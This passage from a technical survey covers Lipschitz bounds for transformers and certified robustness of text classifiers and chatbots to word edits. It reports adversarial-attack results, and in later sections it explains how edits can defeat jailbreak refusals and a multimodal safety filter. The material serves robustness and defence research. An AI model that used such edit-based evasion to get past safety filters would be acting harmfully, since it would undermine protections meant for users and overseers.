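One can bound a network's constant from its weights alone. A layer in a plain network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds fixed numbers, and applies an activation function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For two inputs x and y, the fixed numbers cancel, and the distance after multiplication is

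‖Wx − Wy‖ = ‖W(x − y)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖.

Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the layer's constant is at most ‖W‖. The bounds for successive layers multiply, as for any Lipschitz functions that feed one another, so for k layers,

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₖ‖.

According to *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024), Szegedy and colleagues had already used this bound. It requires no test inputs and little computation. To estimate a spectral norm, a program starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most.

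Small differences in the layers' norms change the bound greatly because the norms are multiplied together. With 32 layers of norm 2, the bound is 2³², or about 4 × 10⁹. With norm 1.1 it is about 21, and with norm 0.9 it is about 0.03. Errors in the constants of individual parts compound too. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that earlier work gave the constant of softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights or probabilities, as 1 when it is 1/2. If each of 32 layers uses softmax once, this error can inflate the product by a factor of about 4 billion.

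Transformers add the output of each block of computation to its input, x + block(x). The Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most 1 plus that of the block. A block with a constant of 1, which doesn't amplify changes in its input, can still double the bound at every step. Keeping the factor down to 1.1 requires a block constant of 0.1.

### Why the product is too high

Suppose a network has two layers and no activation functions. The first layer doubles one number and halves another, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product bound is 4, but the network returns every input unchanged, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Activation functions can lower the true constant further by setting some of the numbers to zero.

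The SeqLip method corrects for this misalignment. Luo and colleagues present an idealised case in which the layers are very wide and their most-stretched directions are random and independent. If those directions also dominate all the others, each connection between two layers divides the bound by about π. For 32 layers, that would divide it by 2.6 × 10¹⁵. The layers of a trained network aren't independent, so this correction doesn't apply directly, but it shows how loose the product bound may be.

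Computing the exact constant is much harder. A ReLU network is linear in each region of inputs where the same units are on (output a positive number), and its constant is the most it stretches distances in any of these regions. With 100 units there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of on and off, about 10³⁰. Many can't occur for any input, but finding out which ones do is also difficult. Virmaux and Scaman proved that the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked for every network would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. Under a stronger standard assumption, no fast method can even approximate the constant well for every network.

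Researchers have developed several compromises between the product and the exact constant. LipSDP uses the fact that the slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. It writes this as a quadratic inequality for each unit and looks for the smallest t for which all the inequalities together guarantee that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² ≤ t · ‖x − y‖².

The Lipschitz constant is then at most √t. Finding t means solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices for which reliable algorithms exist. LipSDP treats the layers together, so its bound can reflect one layer undoing the stretching of another.

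Fast-Lip instead bounds the Lipschitz constant in a small neighbourhood of one input. It computes the range of values that each unit can receive there. Units whose range is entirely positive stay on and those whose range is entirely negative stay off, so Fast-Lip assumes the worst case only for the remaining units. LipMIP finds the exact constant by searching the possible on/off patterns of those units.

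| Method | Inputs covered | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | All | Upper bound | Usually far too high |
| LipSDP | All | Tighter upper bound | Expensive for large networks |
| Fast-Lip | Near one input | Upper bound | Works only for ReLU networks |
| LipMIP | A bounded region | Exact constant of a ReLU network | Feasible only for small networks |
| CLEVER | Near one input | Estimate | The true constant may be higher |

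CLEVER samples gradients around an input and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest gradient in that neighbourhood. It works on larger networks than exact methods do, but it can miss a narrow, steep region between the samples.

### From a constant to a safe radius

The spacing rule for tests of a bracket used the ratio m/L of margin to constant. A classifier needs a slightly different rule because it compares two scores that can both move. Let m be the gap between its highest and second-highest scores, and let L be the constant of the whole list of scores in Euclidean distance. If the input moves by a distance r, the list moves by at most L·r. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. If the list moves by L·r, each of the two then changes by L·r/√2, and the gap shrinks by √2·L·r. The label can't change as long as

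r < m / (√2 · L).

With a gap of 2 and a constant of 10, the safe radius is 0.14, or 0.0022 per pixel if an attacker spreads the change evenly over 4,096 pixels. With the constant of 4 × 10⁹ from multiplying the constants of 32 layers, the radius falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The certificate is still correct, but it's useless because any change that a camera could record is larger than that.

A local constant can give a much larger radius, but the guarantee applies only in the neighbourhood where that constant holds. If the formula gives a radius of 0.3 and the constant holds within 0.2 of the image, the guarantee stops at 0.2. A larger neighbourhood may contain steeper regions and so have a higher constant.

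The constant also means little without the margin. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing all of a classifier's scores by L gives it a constant of 1. The margin shrinks by the same factor, so the radius and every label stay the same. A low constant may therefore result from rescaling alone.

To enlarge the radius itself, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class during training. The correct class then scores highest only if its original lead is large enough for a safe radius of c. Training can achieve this by increasing the margins or reducing L. The method works better when the computed L overstates the true value by less.

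A smaller Lipschitz bound can accompany greater resistance to adversarial attack. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compared two small image networks, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both labelled about 45% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. As the permitted perturbation grew, the network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more gradually. It was also less confident on unaltered images, as one would expect if its scores changed more slowly. The experiment supports the connection, but the networks differed in training algorithm as well as in the constraint on their weights. And because 45% is low accuracy for ten classes, the experiment doesn't show that a good classifier can have a bound near 15.

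### Attention has no global constant

The product bound needs a Lipschitz constant for every part of the network. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved that no single constant holds for all inputs to the attention used in standard transformers. The score between two tokens is a dot product, which multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other and adds the results. When those numbers are large, a small change in one token can change the scores enough to shift its attention weights from some tokens to others.

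An example with one number per token shows the effect. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 100 and −100, and the score between two tokens is the product of their values. The first token's scores are all zero, so it gives each token a third of its attention, and the weighted average is 0. If the first token's value rises to 0.01, its scores for the other two become 1 and −1. The weights become 24%, 67% and 9%, and the average rises to 57.5.

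If the other two values are s and −s, the slope at zero is (1 + 2s²)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, the slope contains the variance of the tokens' values. This variance can be arbitrarily large, so no constant bounds the slope.

The theorem depends on inputs having no size limit. If every value in the example has to lie between −10 and 10, the slope at zero can't exceed 67. More generally, Kim and colleagues note that attention has a Lipschitz constant on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Castin and colleagues explain that transformers normally meet this condition because a normalisation layer rescales each token's vector before attention, so the vectors' maximum length depends only on the model's parameters. The lack of a global Lipschitz constant is therefore not evidence that a chatbot's response is unbounded.

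Normalisation also magnifies small differences when a vector's entries have little spread. Models limit this effect by adding a small constant to the variance before dividing. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, a common choice, the slope stays below about 316. Even so, two normalisations per layer in a 32-layer network could contribute a factor of 316⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁶⁰, to a product bound. The bound can therefore still be very large even when restricting the inputs to attention makes it finite.

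Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention whose Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed number of tokens, even when the inputs are unbounded. It bases the score on the squared distance between two tokens, so closer tokens get more weight. The bound on the constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. This result is useful for designing new models but doesn't apply to existing ones, which use dot products.

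### The effect of prompt length

For standard attention with bounded inputs, Castin and colleagues derived a constant that depends on the number of tokens n:

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n).

R is the maximum length of a token vector. The matrix A determines the attention scores, and V transforms the vectors that attention averages. The bound grows in proportion to √n, so going from 100 to 10,000 tokens raises it about tenfold. For decoders, a similar formula holds with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. An earlier bound by Hu and colleagues grew roughly with the square of n.

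The square root arises when many positions attend to the same token. Suppose all n positions give one token their full attention, and V leaves vectors unchanged. If that token moves by 0.01, each of the n outputs also moves by 0.01, so the full list of outputs moves a Euclidean distance of 0.01·√n. Part of the growth therefore comes from measuring all positions together, while the next-token prediction uses only the output at the last position.

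Castin and colleagues also proved that some inputs reach this rate of growth, up to a constant factor, as long as n is below a limit that depends exponentially on the size of the tokens and the scores. Based on the values they measured in BERT and GPT-2, that limit would be at least about 10⁸⁷ tokens. There is also a bound that stops growing with length, but it is useful only for sequences longer than any text.

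The sensitivity of attention layers grew more slowly with input length on ordinary text than in the worst case. Castin and colleagues fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles through BERT and an untrained GPT-2, and measured the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers. It grew roughly as n^¼, where n is the number of tokens, so a hundred times as many tokens would raise it by a factor of about 3.2. It grew as √n on inputs built to provoke a strong response, in which one token was set apart from a cluster of identical ones.

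The trained version of GPT-2 was an exception, as its constant could grow faster than √n even on real text, apparently because longer inputs had larger token vectors. This doesn't contradict the bound, which also depends on R, but it makes the n^¼ result a less reliable guide to chatbots. The passages were also short and the measurements covered single layers, so they don't show how a whole model's sensitivity changes between a 50-token question and a 50,000-token document.

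Yudin and colleagues obtained a tighter bound for vision transformers by including a term for the sensitivity of softmax at the current attention weights. This sensitivity reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens each have half the weight. It is 0.04 when the weights are 98% and 2%, and 0.01 when 100 tokens have equal weight. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is split evenly between two tokens, much as greedy decoding is least stable when the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probability.

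On 5,000 photographs, each a sequence of 196 tokens, the new bound was lower than earlier ones in every head and layer of a large vision transformer. In the worst case the bound can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so it may lose this advantage on long prompts.

Yudin and colleagues also trained models with a penalty on this softmax term. The strictest version made the CIFAR-100 model less sensitive but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 91.1% to 88.8%. Accuracy rose from 13% to 19% against PGD with changes of up to 4/255, but only from 2.1% to 3.6% against AutoAttack, the strongest attack they used.

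### Training a transformer under a bound

Newhouse and colleagues tried to keep the Lipschitz bound of an entire language model under control throughout training. They replaced or removed every component that lacked a suitable constant. Instead of adding a block's output to its input, their model takes a weighted average of the two:

(N − 1)/N · x + 1/N · block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of 1, so does the average, and the bound no longer doubles at each step. They scaled down the attention scores so that attention has a constant of at most 1 when its inputs have size 1. They also removed layer normalisation and limited the size of the embeddings.

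After every training step, their program reduced the norm of any weight matrix that exceeded a fixed limit. Spectral normalisation does this by dividing the whole matrix by its norm. The soft cap shrinks the directions that the matrix stretches most and leaves the others almost unchanged. The limit is easier to enforce when each training step changes a matrix by at most a known amount. Muon, a training algorithm with this property, gave better results for a given bound than the widely used AdamW in trials with 1,600 small image networks and 800 small transformers.

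On Shakespeare's text, a model with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of the tokens correctly. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully, and the two models used different training algorithms. The result still shows that a small transformer can learn something useful under a strict bound.

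They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The model with a norm limit of 16 trained on 2.8 billion tokens, and the others in the table trained on 0.7 billion. An activation is an intermediate number that the network computes to produce its output.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
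| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (baseline) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, which is equivalent on average to guessing among about 156 equally likely tokens. The baseline had a loss of 3.28, equivalent to about 27 tokens. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

The Lipschitz bound jumps because the norms of the weight matrices multiply. A block with two weight matrices of norm 16 can have a Lipschitz constant of about 16 × 16 / 1.13, or 227. Larger weights also permit larger activations, which raise the bound for attention in later layers. Newhouse and colleagues found that their bound rises quickly with depth unless the norms stay at 1.

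A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful in practice, and no test could come close to contradicting it. Near 1, the smallest change a computer can make to a 64-bit floating-point number is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Even for an input change that small, the bound allows the output to change by up to 2 × 10²⁴⁸.

No activation exceeded 160 in a batch of 393,000 tokens, which Newhouse and colleagues take as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. The bound is therefore very likely loose, especially since they combined the layers' constants in the simplest way. But small outputs don't imply low sensitivity. The function sin(1,000,000x) always lies between −1 and 1, yet its slope reaches a million. The model's true constant could be 100 or 10 million, and we couldn't tell which from its activations. Measuring local constants directly on real prompts would be more informative.

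Limiting the weights let the models train stably without layer normalisation, while the same design without weight limits failed to train. For a safety argument, the important result is that achieving a small proven bound reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half. A better architecture or a tighter way of computing the bound might reduce that loss, and 145 million parameters is very small for a language model today.

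A 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke offers one possible reason for the conflict between accuracy and smoothness. They proved that fitting noisy data smoothly can take far more parameters than just fitting it. If a model with p parameters fits n training examples of d numbers each with training error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly √(nd/p).

A model with 60,000 parameters may be able to fit the labels of 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, but its Lipschitz constant would have to be at least about 28. Reducing this constant to about 1 would take at least 47 million parameters. These figures leave out factors that the theorem doesn't specify precisely.

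The theorem gives a lower limit, so adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. It also assumes certain things about how the inputs are distributed and how the model depends on its parameters. It's unclear how well these assumptions describe language models, whose inputs come from a finite list of tokens and which often see most of their training text only once. A shortage of parameters could explain the results of Newhouse and colleagues, but their results don't test this, because the models in the table all had about the same number of parameters.

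### From embeddings to edits

Even a small, exact Lipschitz constant for a language model would not be enough to determine what happens when a user changes a word. The constant would apply to embeddings, and those of different tokens are a fixed distance apart. Suppose the gap between the top two logits is 2 and the constant is 10, which gives a safe radius of 0.14. If the nearest other token is 0.5 away, the certificate covers no replacements, only points between tokens, which no prompt can contain. The gap would have to exceed √2 × 10 × 0.5, or 7.1, to cover the nearest replacement.

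The model with the bound of 10 also has this problem. Newhouse and colleagues measure a vector's size by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. By this measure, two embeddings of size 1 that point in unrelated directions are about 1.4 apart, so replacing one with the other could move the logits by 14 without violating the bound. That figure is an average over a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, so a single logit could move much further.

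An image attack adds up thousands of changes that are each too small to see, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker working with text has to make a few large changes instead. A Lipschitz bound based on the usual distance doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because that distance compares only sequences of equal length. A very low Lipschitz constant could also prevent the model from telling apart opposites such as "open" and "shut", which can have similar embeddings.

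Lipschitz bounds still apply where a model's inputs are continuous. They could limit how far rounding errors shift the logits, if the constant is tight enough. They also apply to models that accept images, since an attacker can change pixels in small steps.

For text, Luo and colleagues recommend a Lipschitz constant based on edit distance. The number of prompts within a given number of edits is finite, so one could in principle check them all. Replacing one token in a 100-token prompt with any other from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives about 5 million prompts, and replacing two gives about 12 trillion.

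## Worst-case edits to text and certificates against them

A tester who can't run every prompt within a few edits of a given one can search for the worst of them, or prove a limit on the damage any of them can do. A search can find failures, but only a proof can rule them out. So far, usable proofs cover only small edits, and most apply to systems that run a model thousands of times for each answer.

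### The worst wording and the average one

A model can perform very badly on a reworded prompt even when the meaning is unchanged. In a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, cited by Sadrieh, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 9.38% on the worst of the equivalent prompts and 45.48 points higher on the best.

This gap still understates what an adversary can do, because each prompt it compares is used for every question. Suppose a test has ten wordings of each question, and a model fails each question in exactly one of them. If the failures are spread evenly, every wording scores 90% and the gap is zero. An adversary who can pick a different wording for each question lowers the score to 0%.

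An adversary can also write new wordings. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, ran five automated attacks on classifiers that label film reviews positive or negative. One classifier, trained with FreeLB, a method meant to make it resist attacks, labelled 94% of 200 unaltered reviews correctly. Each attack could query it up to 3,000 times per review.

| Attack | Main kind of edit | Accuracy after the attack |
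|---|---|---|
| BAE-I | Inserted words | 73% |
| DeepWordBug | Changed characters | 48.5% |
| TextFooler | Similar words | 10% |
| BERT-Attack | Similar words | 6% |

Some of these edits may have changed what the review meant. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline whose response to delays was "thoughtful". Replacing that word with "polite" can change a model's verdict, but "polite" is also weaker praise. Even so, a fall from 94% to 6% is far larger than the average effects of random typing errors and paraphrases on newer models.

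Irrelevant text can also cause errors. In *Brittlebench*, padding did so on school mathematics, even though nobody had searched for the most harmful padding. Carefully selected text can defeat a chatbot's safety training.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the model's weights. Cohen and colleagues published the standard version for images in 2019. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, describe its steps:

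1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each one. The change to every pixel comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the labels. The most frequent label is the answer.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower limit on the probability of that label, at a stated level of confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

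If an attacker changes the image slightly, the new distribution of noisy copies still overlaps almost completely with the old one. The classifier gives a noisy copy the same label whichever image it came from, so the votes can change only to the extent that the two distributions don't overlap. Voting over a few prompt formats made GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 more consistent, but it has no such guarantee because the votes on the tested formats don't limit what the vote on a new format can be.

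Let pA be the probability of the most frequent label and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues showed that the majority label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of draws fall below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

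R = 0.25 · (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

For a 64 by 64 pixel image, that is a change of 0.01 to every pixel, the same size as the attack on the weighted sum in the previous section.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, also give the lowest share of votes that the label can have after the image moves by a distance r:

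lowest share = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

In the example, at least 75% of the votes remain after a move of 0.3, and at least half remain after a move of 0.64. On the scale of Φ⁻¹, the vote has a margin of 1.28, and the smoothed system has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, which is 2 here. Dividing the margin by the constant gives 0.64, and the rule for spacing tests of a bracket uses the same kind of division. The constant depends only on the noise, so it holds for any classifier, even one whose layer norms multiply to a bound like 10²⁶⁴.

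More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes the image harder to recognise. Doubling σ to 1 would double the radius to 1.28 if 90% of the votes still agreed, but if agreement fell to 70%, the radius would be only 0.52.

The true value of pA is unknown, so the program must estimate it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 0.883, and the radius shrinks from 0.64 to about 0.6. The number of copies also limits the largest radius the method can prove. At 99.9% confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 1.23, and 100,000 give 1.91. Earlier analyses called for 10,000 to 100,000 runs per image, but Seferis and colleagues argue that a hundredth or a thousandth of that number is enough, with little loss of radius.

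### Deleting words at random

Words are discrete, so numerical noise can't be added to them directly. It can be added to their embeddings, but Huang and colleagues note that the resulting certificates typically don't cover even one edit to the text. Their method instead deletes each word with a fixed probability, gives the remaining words to a classifier, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose the probability of deletion is 0.9 and an attacker replaces two words. Both replacements are deleted with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves the same text as the original would have. Only the other 19% of runs can give a different answer, so the share of votes for any answer can fall by at most 0.19. If there are two possible answers and the leading one has more than 69% of the votes, it keeps its majority regardless of which two words the attacker replaces or what the replacements are.

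Deletion also protects against insertions and against deletions by the attacker. An inserted word disappears in 90% of runs, just as a replaced word does. A formula that Huang and colleagues derive for a fixed deletion rate gives the share of votes needed for each kind of edit, apart from a negligible correction:

| Number of edits | Share needed if the attacker replaces words | Inserts words | Deletes words |
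|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 61.7% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 76.2% | 67.2% |
| 6 | 96.9% | 94.1% | 73.4% |
| 7 | Impossible | Impossible | 76.1% |

Word replacements limit the certified radius because they have the largest possible effect. Even a unanimous vote can certify at most three replacements at a deletion rate of 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. At 50%, it certifies nothing, because a single replaced word survives in half of the runs.

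These limits don't depend on the length of the text, although length determines how much the classifier has to work with. After 90% deletion, a 20-word sentence has about two words left and a 1,000-word review has about 100. The longer text can afford to lose more. AdaptDel therefore sets the deletion rate for a text of n words to

the larger of p and 1 − k/n,

where p is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words to keep. With p = 0.9 and k = 23, a 1,000-word review loses 97.7% of its words, and a unanimous vote could certify up to 29 replacements.

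A variable rate makes the proof harder. When an attacker inserts a word, the text gets longer and the deletion rate changes, so the two sets of shortened texts have slightly different probabilities even after the inserted word is deleted. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues consider the least favourable classifier that could have produced the observed votes. Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem. The program then checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a given total, and increases the total until the majority is no longer guaranteed.

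### Certified sizes and accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of text, using RoBERTa, a small language model, as the classifier. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The radius is the number of word edits the certificate covers, averaged over all texts, with wrongly labelled texts counted as zero.

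| Task | Average length | Accuracy without smoothing | AdaptDel: accuracy and radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy and radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five classes | 134 words | 69.3% | 57.0%, 1.0 words | 56.2%, 0.8 words |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.0%, 2.9 words | 88.1%, 2.8 words |
| Spam detection | 228 words | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6.3 words | 96.9%, 12.4 words |
| Unreliable news | 270 words | 99.2% | 97.9%, 5.7 words | 95.1%, 10.7 words |

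The certificates work best where the evidence is spread through the text. Most spam is still recognisable from a tenth of its words, but the difference between two adjacent restaurant ratings may depend on one phrase. At least half of the Yelp reviews had no certified edits.

Accuracy trades off against radius. On the film reviews, raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 80% to 95% increased the average radius from 1.6 to 4.3 words but lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 85.3%.

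Huang and colleagues also report that their methods certified a median region up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods did. The size of a region is the number of texts within its radius. Each additional edit multiplies that number by roughly ten million, because the attacker can choose from many words and positions, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

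A larger certificate didn't make the system harder to attack in practice. When TextFooler attacked the film-review classifiers, accuracy fell to 48.5% with AdaptDel and 53% with an older method that deletes words at a fixed rate. With 200 reviews, that difference could be due to chance. Both did much better than the FreeLB classifier, which scored 10% under attack despite being more accurate on unaltered reviews. The attacks could make more edits than the certificates cover, so these failures don't contradict the proofs.

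A classifier with a small certified radius may still withstand many more edits, because the proof uses only the vote count and assumes the worst classifier compatible with it. Each certificate has a confidence of 95%, so sampling error can make the procedure wrong in up to 5% of cases.

A Lipschitz constant for edit distance would give a certificate without sampling. If the gap between two scores is 1 and one edit can change it by at most 0.4, two edits cannot change the label. According to Huang and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues built such certificates for convolutional networks, which process text through a sliding window of neighbouring words. Their method works only for that design, and both its accuracy and its guarantees are considerably weaker than those of smoothing. Huang and colleagues review no comparable method for the designs behind today's language models.

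### Attempts to certify larger models

Random deletion treats the classifier as a black box, so in principle it also works with a commercial chatbot. But a chatbot may do badly on a text with nine tenths of its words missing. RoBERTa had the advantage of fine-tuning on shortened texts.

CluCERT is designed to keep the altered text readable. A language model ranks the words by importance, and a fixed number of the most important ones are kept. CluCERT then keeps a random selection of these and replaces the rest with words of similar meaning, mostly from a synonym dictionary. A separate program groups the altered texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group. The chatbot answers each remaining version, and the majority answer becomes the final one.

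Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered versions of each input. They report average radii of 1.58 words for the sentiment of short film-review sentences, 3.51 for the topic of news articles, and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. An earlier method that masks words without restoring them averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

The average radius of 1.16 for mathematics is hard to accept as a certificate. If Tom has five apples and buys three more, replacing "three" with "four" edits one word and changes the right answer from eight to nine. A certificate with a radius of 1 would mean that the system still answers eight. The average also implies that some problems have a radius of 2 or more. A system with correct certificates of that size would give the same answer even when the numbers in the problem changed.

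More likely, the proof doesn't fully cover the procedure. Let n be the number of words, s the number kept at random and d the number that an attacker replaces. Wang and colleagues limit the change in an answer's share of the votes to

γ · (1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The fraction is the probability that none of the attacker's words are among those kept. If two of 20 words change and the program keeps two, the expression in brackets is 0.195, close to the 0.19 for random deletion. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and represents how likely the answer is to change when an altered word remains.

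A strict certificate would need the highest γ over all possible edits. Wang and colleagues can't measure that, so they substitute the share of votes on the original text and acknowledge that this assumes independence. A γ below 1 gives a larger radius than the deletion argument would.

The proof also assumes that two texts become identical once the program has masked the words on which they differ. That is true if the program deletes the masked words, but if it replaces them with synonyms, the result depends on the original words. A number has few synonyms and may survive the masking unchanged, in which case the vote would not measure how much the answer depends on it. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text, and an edit to the full text could change which words the first step keeps. The reported radii are therefore better read as estimates of stability than as guarantees.

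*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes another claim that is inconsistent with its own arithmetic. The paper aims to certify that a model keeps refusing a harmful request after an attacker edits it. Its method hides a random part of the request and takes a majority vote. With 70% of the tokens visible, it reports average radii of about 14 to 15 tokens in one comparison and a median of 8 in another.

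Let ρ be the probability that all the attacker's tokens are hidden. The proof arrives at the condition

pA − pB > 2 · (1 − ρ),

but the theorem and the program use 1 − 2ρ on the right-hand side, which is smaller by exactly 1. With 70% of tokens visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single edited token. The proof then requires a lead of more than 1.4, and no lead can exceed 1. At that setting, the method can't certify even one edit. The reported fall in successful attacks may still be real, but it is an experimental result about particular attacks.

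### Certifying a verdict on generated text

A chatbot will rarely give exactly the same answer to two noisy versions of a prompt, so if every distinct text counts as its own class, no answer gets a majority. Seferis and colleagues add a second program, which they call an oracle, to sort the answers into a few classes. It may label them as harmful or harmless, match them to a robot's list of permitted actions, or group those with the same meaning. Smoothing then works as it does for images, and the certificate covers the answer's class.

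The oracle may be another language model and can make mistakes. Suppose it mislabels an answer with probability ε, in either direction. If the true share of harmless answers is p, the share it labels harmless is q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, which gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues prove that p is at least q whenever q is above one half and ε is below one half, so one can use q as a lower bound on p without knowing ε.

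This depends on the errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose only 40% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of them correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the answers harmless. Its overall error rate is 24%, well below one half, yet its majority verdict is wrong because most of the answers are harmful. The certificate still guarantees that the majority verdict won't change within the radius, but not that the verdict is right. A language model that judges harm could easily be more lenient than strict.

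Seferis and colleagues add noise only to the image that accompanies a prompt, so their certificate doesn't cover edits to the text. Delattre and colleagues certify LLaVA-Guard against edits to both. LLaVA-Guard is a filter that inspects an image and a text before either reaches a chatbot. Some images and texts are harmless separately but hateful in combination, so the filter has to judge them together. Delattre and colleagues also prove that separate certificates for the image and the text don't in general imply a certificate for both.

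They built 400 such pairs from a collection of hateful memes and report averages for the 100 on which at least one method certified something. For those 100 pairs, the filter's "unsafe" verdict withstood an average of 3.07 appended tokens. Counting the other 300 pairs as zero lowers the average to about 0.8. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average for the 100 pairs was 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, in which case the verdict should change.

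Even these radii depend on an unusual voting rule. The smoothed filter flags a pair if more than 0.0046% of its noisy versions, or about one in 22,000, look unsafe. This makes it very hard for an attacker to get an unsafe pair through, but it also makes false alarms more likely, because a harmless pair has to look harmless in practically every noisy version. The default procedure takes 10,000 runs and about 500 seconds per pair on a high-end processor. A faster variant takes 44 seconds but certifies only smaller changes.

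These certificates all guarantee that a label stays the same, such as a chatbot's refusal of a request or a robot's choice of action. That may be enough for some uses, but none of the certificates covers the facts, figures or reasoning in a longer answer.

### Meaning and edit distance

Because edit distance ignores meaning, a certificate can cover edits that change the meaning and miss paraphrases that preserve it. A system with a certified radius of one word around "Is the valve shut?" would have to give the same answer to "Is the valve open?", while even a radius of three would exclude the paraphrase "Has someone closed the valve?". The radius should be zero for a short question in which every word matters.

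Long texts tolerate more edits, but ordinary changes can still far exceed the certified radius. With the default settings of Romanou and colleagues, about half the words in a text get a typing error. In a film review of average length, that is more than 100 edits, compared with a certified radius of about three. Rewording a whole paragraph takes a similar number of edits. A certificate doesn't show how often such changes affect the answer. Estimating that requires a sample of the changes users make.

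The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, not to the model inside it. A developer who certifies a classifier with AdaptDel but then runs it once on each full text, because that takes less compute and is more accurate, has no certificate for the system in use. To keep the certificate, the developer has to run the vote on every input. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 runs to choose an answer and another 4,000 to certify it, which takes about two to four seconds per text with their small classifier. With a chatbot that costs a tenth of a cent per call, those 5,000 runs would cost five dollars per question.

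That may be acceptable for a few important decisions, such as whether to block an account or release a payment, if they depend on evidence spread through a long document. It is a poor fit for a ten-word instruction, because there is little text to spare and a single changed word may be the user's correction.

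## Describing sensitivity with statistics

With a representative sample of the prompts people write, a developer can give up the claim that no small change matters and make a weaker one. The weaker claim is that, under a stated distribution of prompts and changes to them, the system fails with at most a stated probability, at a stated confidence. In symbols, if X is a random prompt from the distribution D, the tester claims with confidence 1 − α that

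P(the system fails on X) ≤ p.

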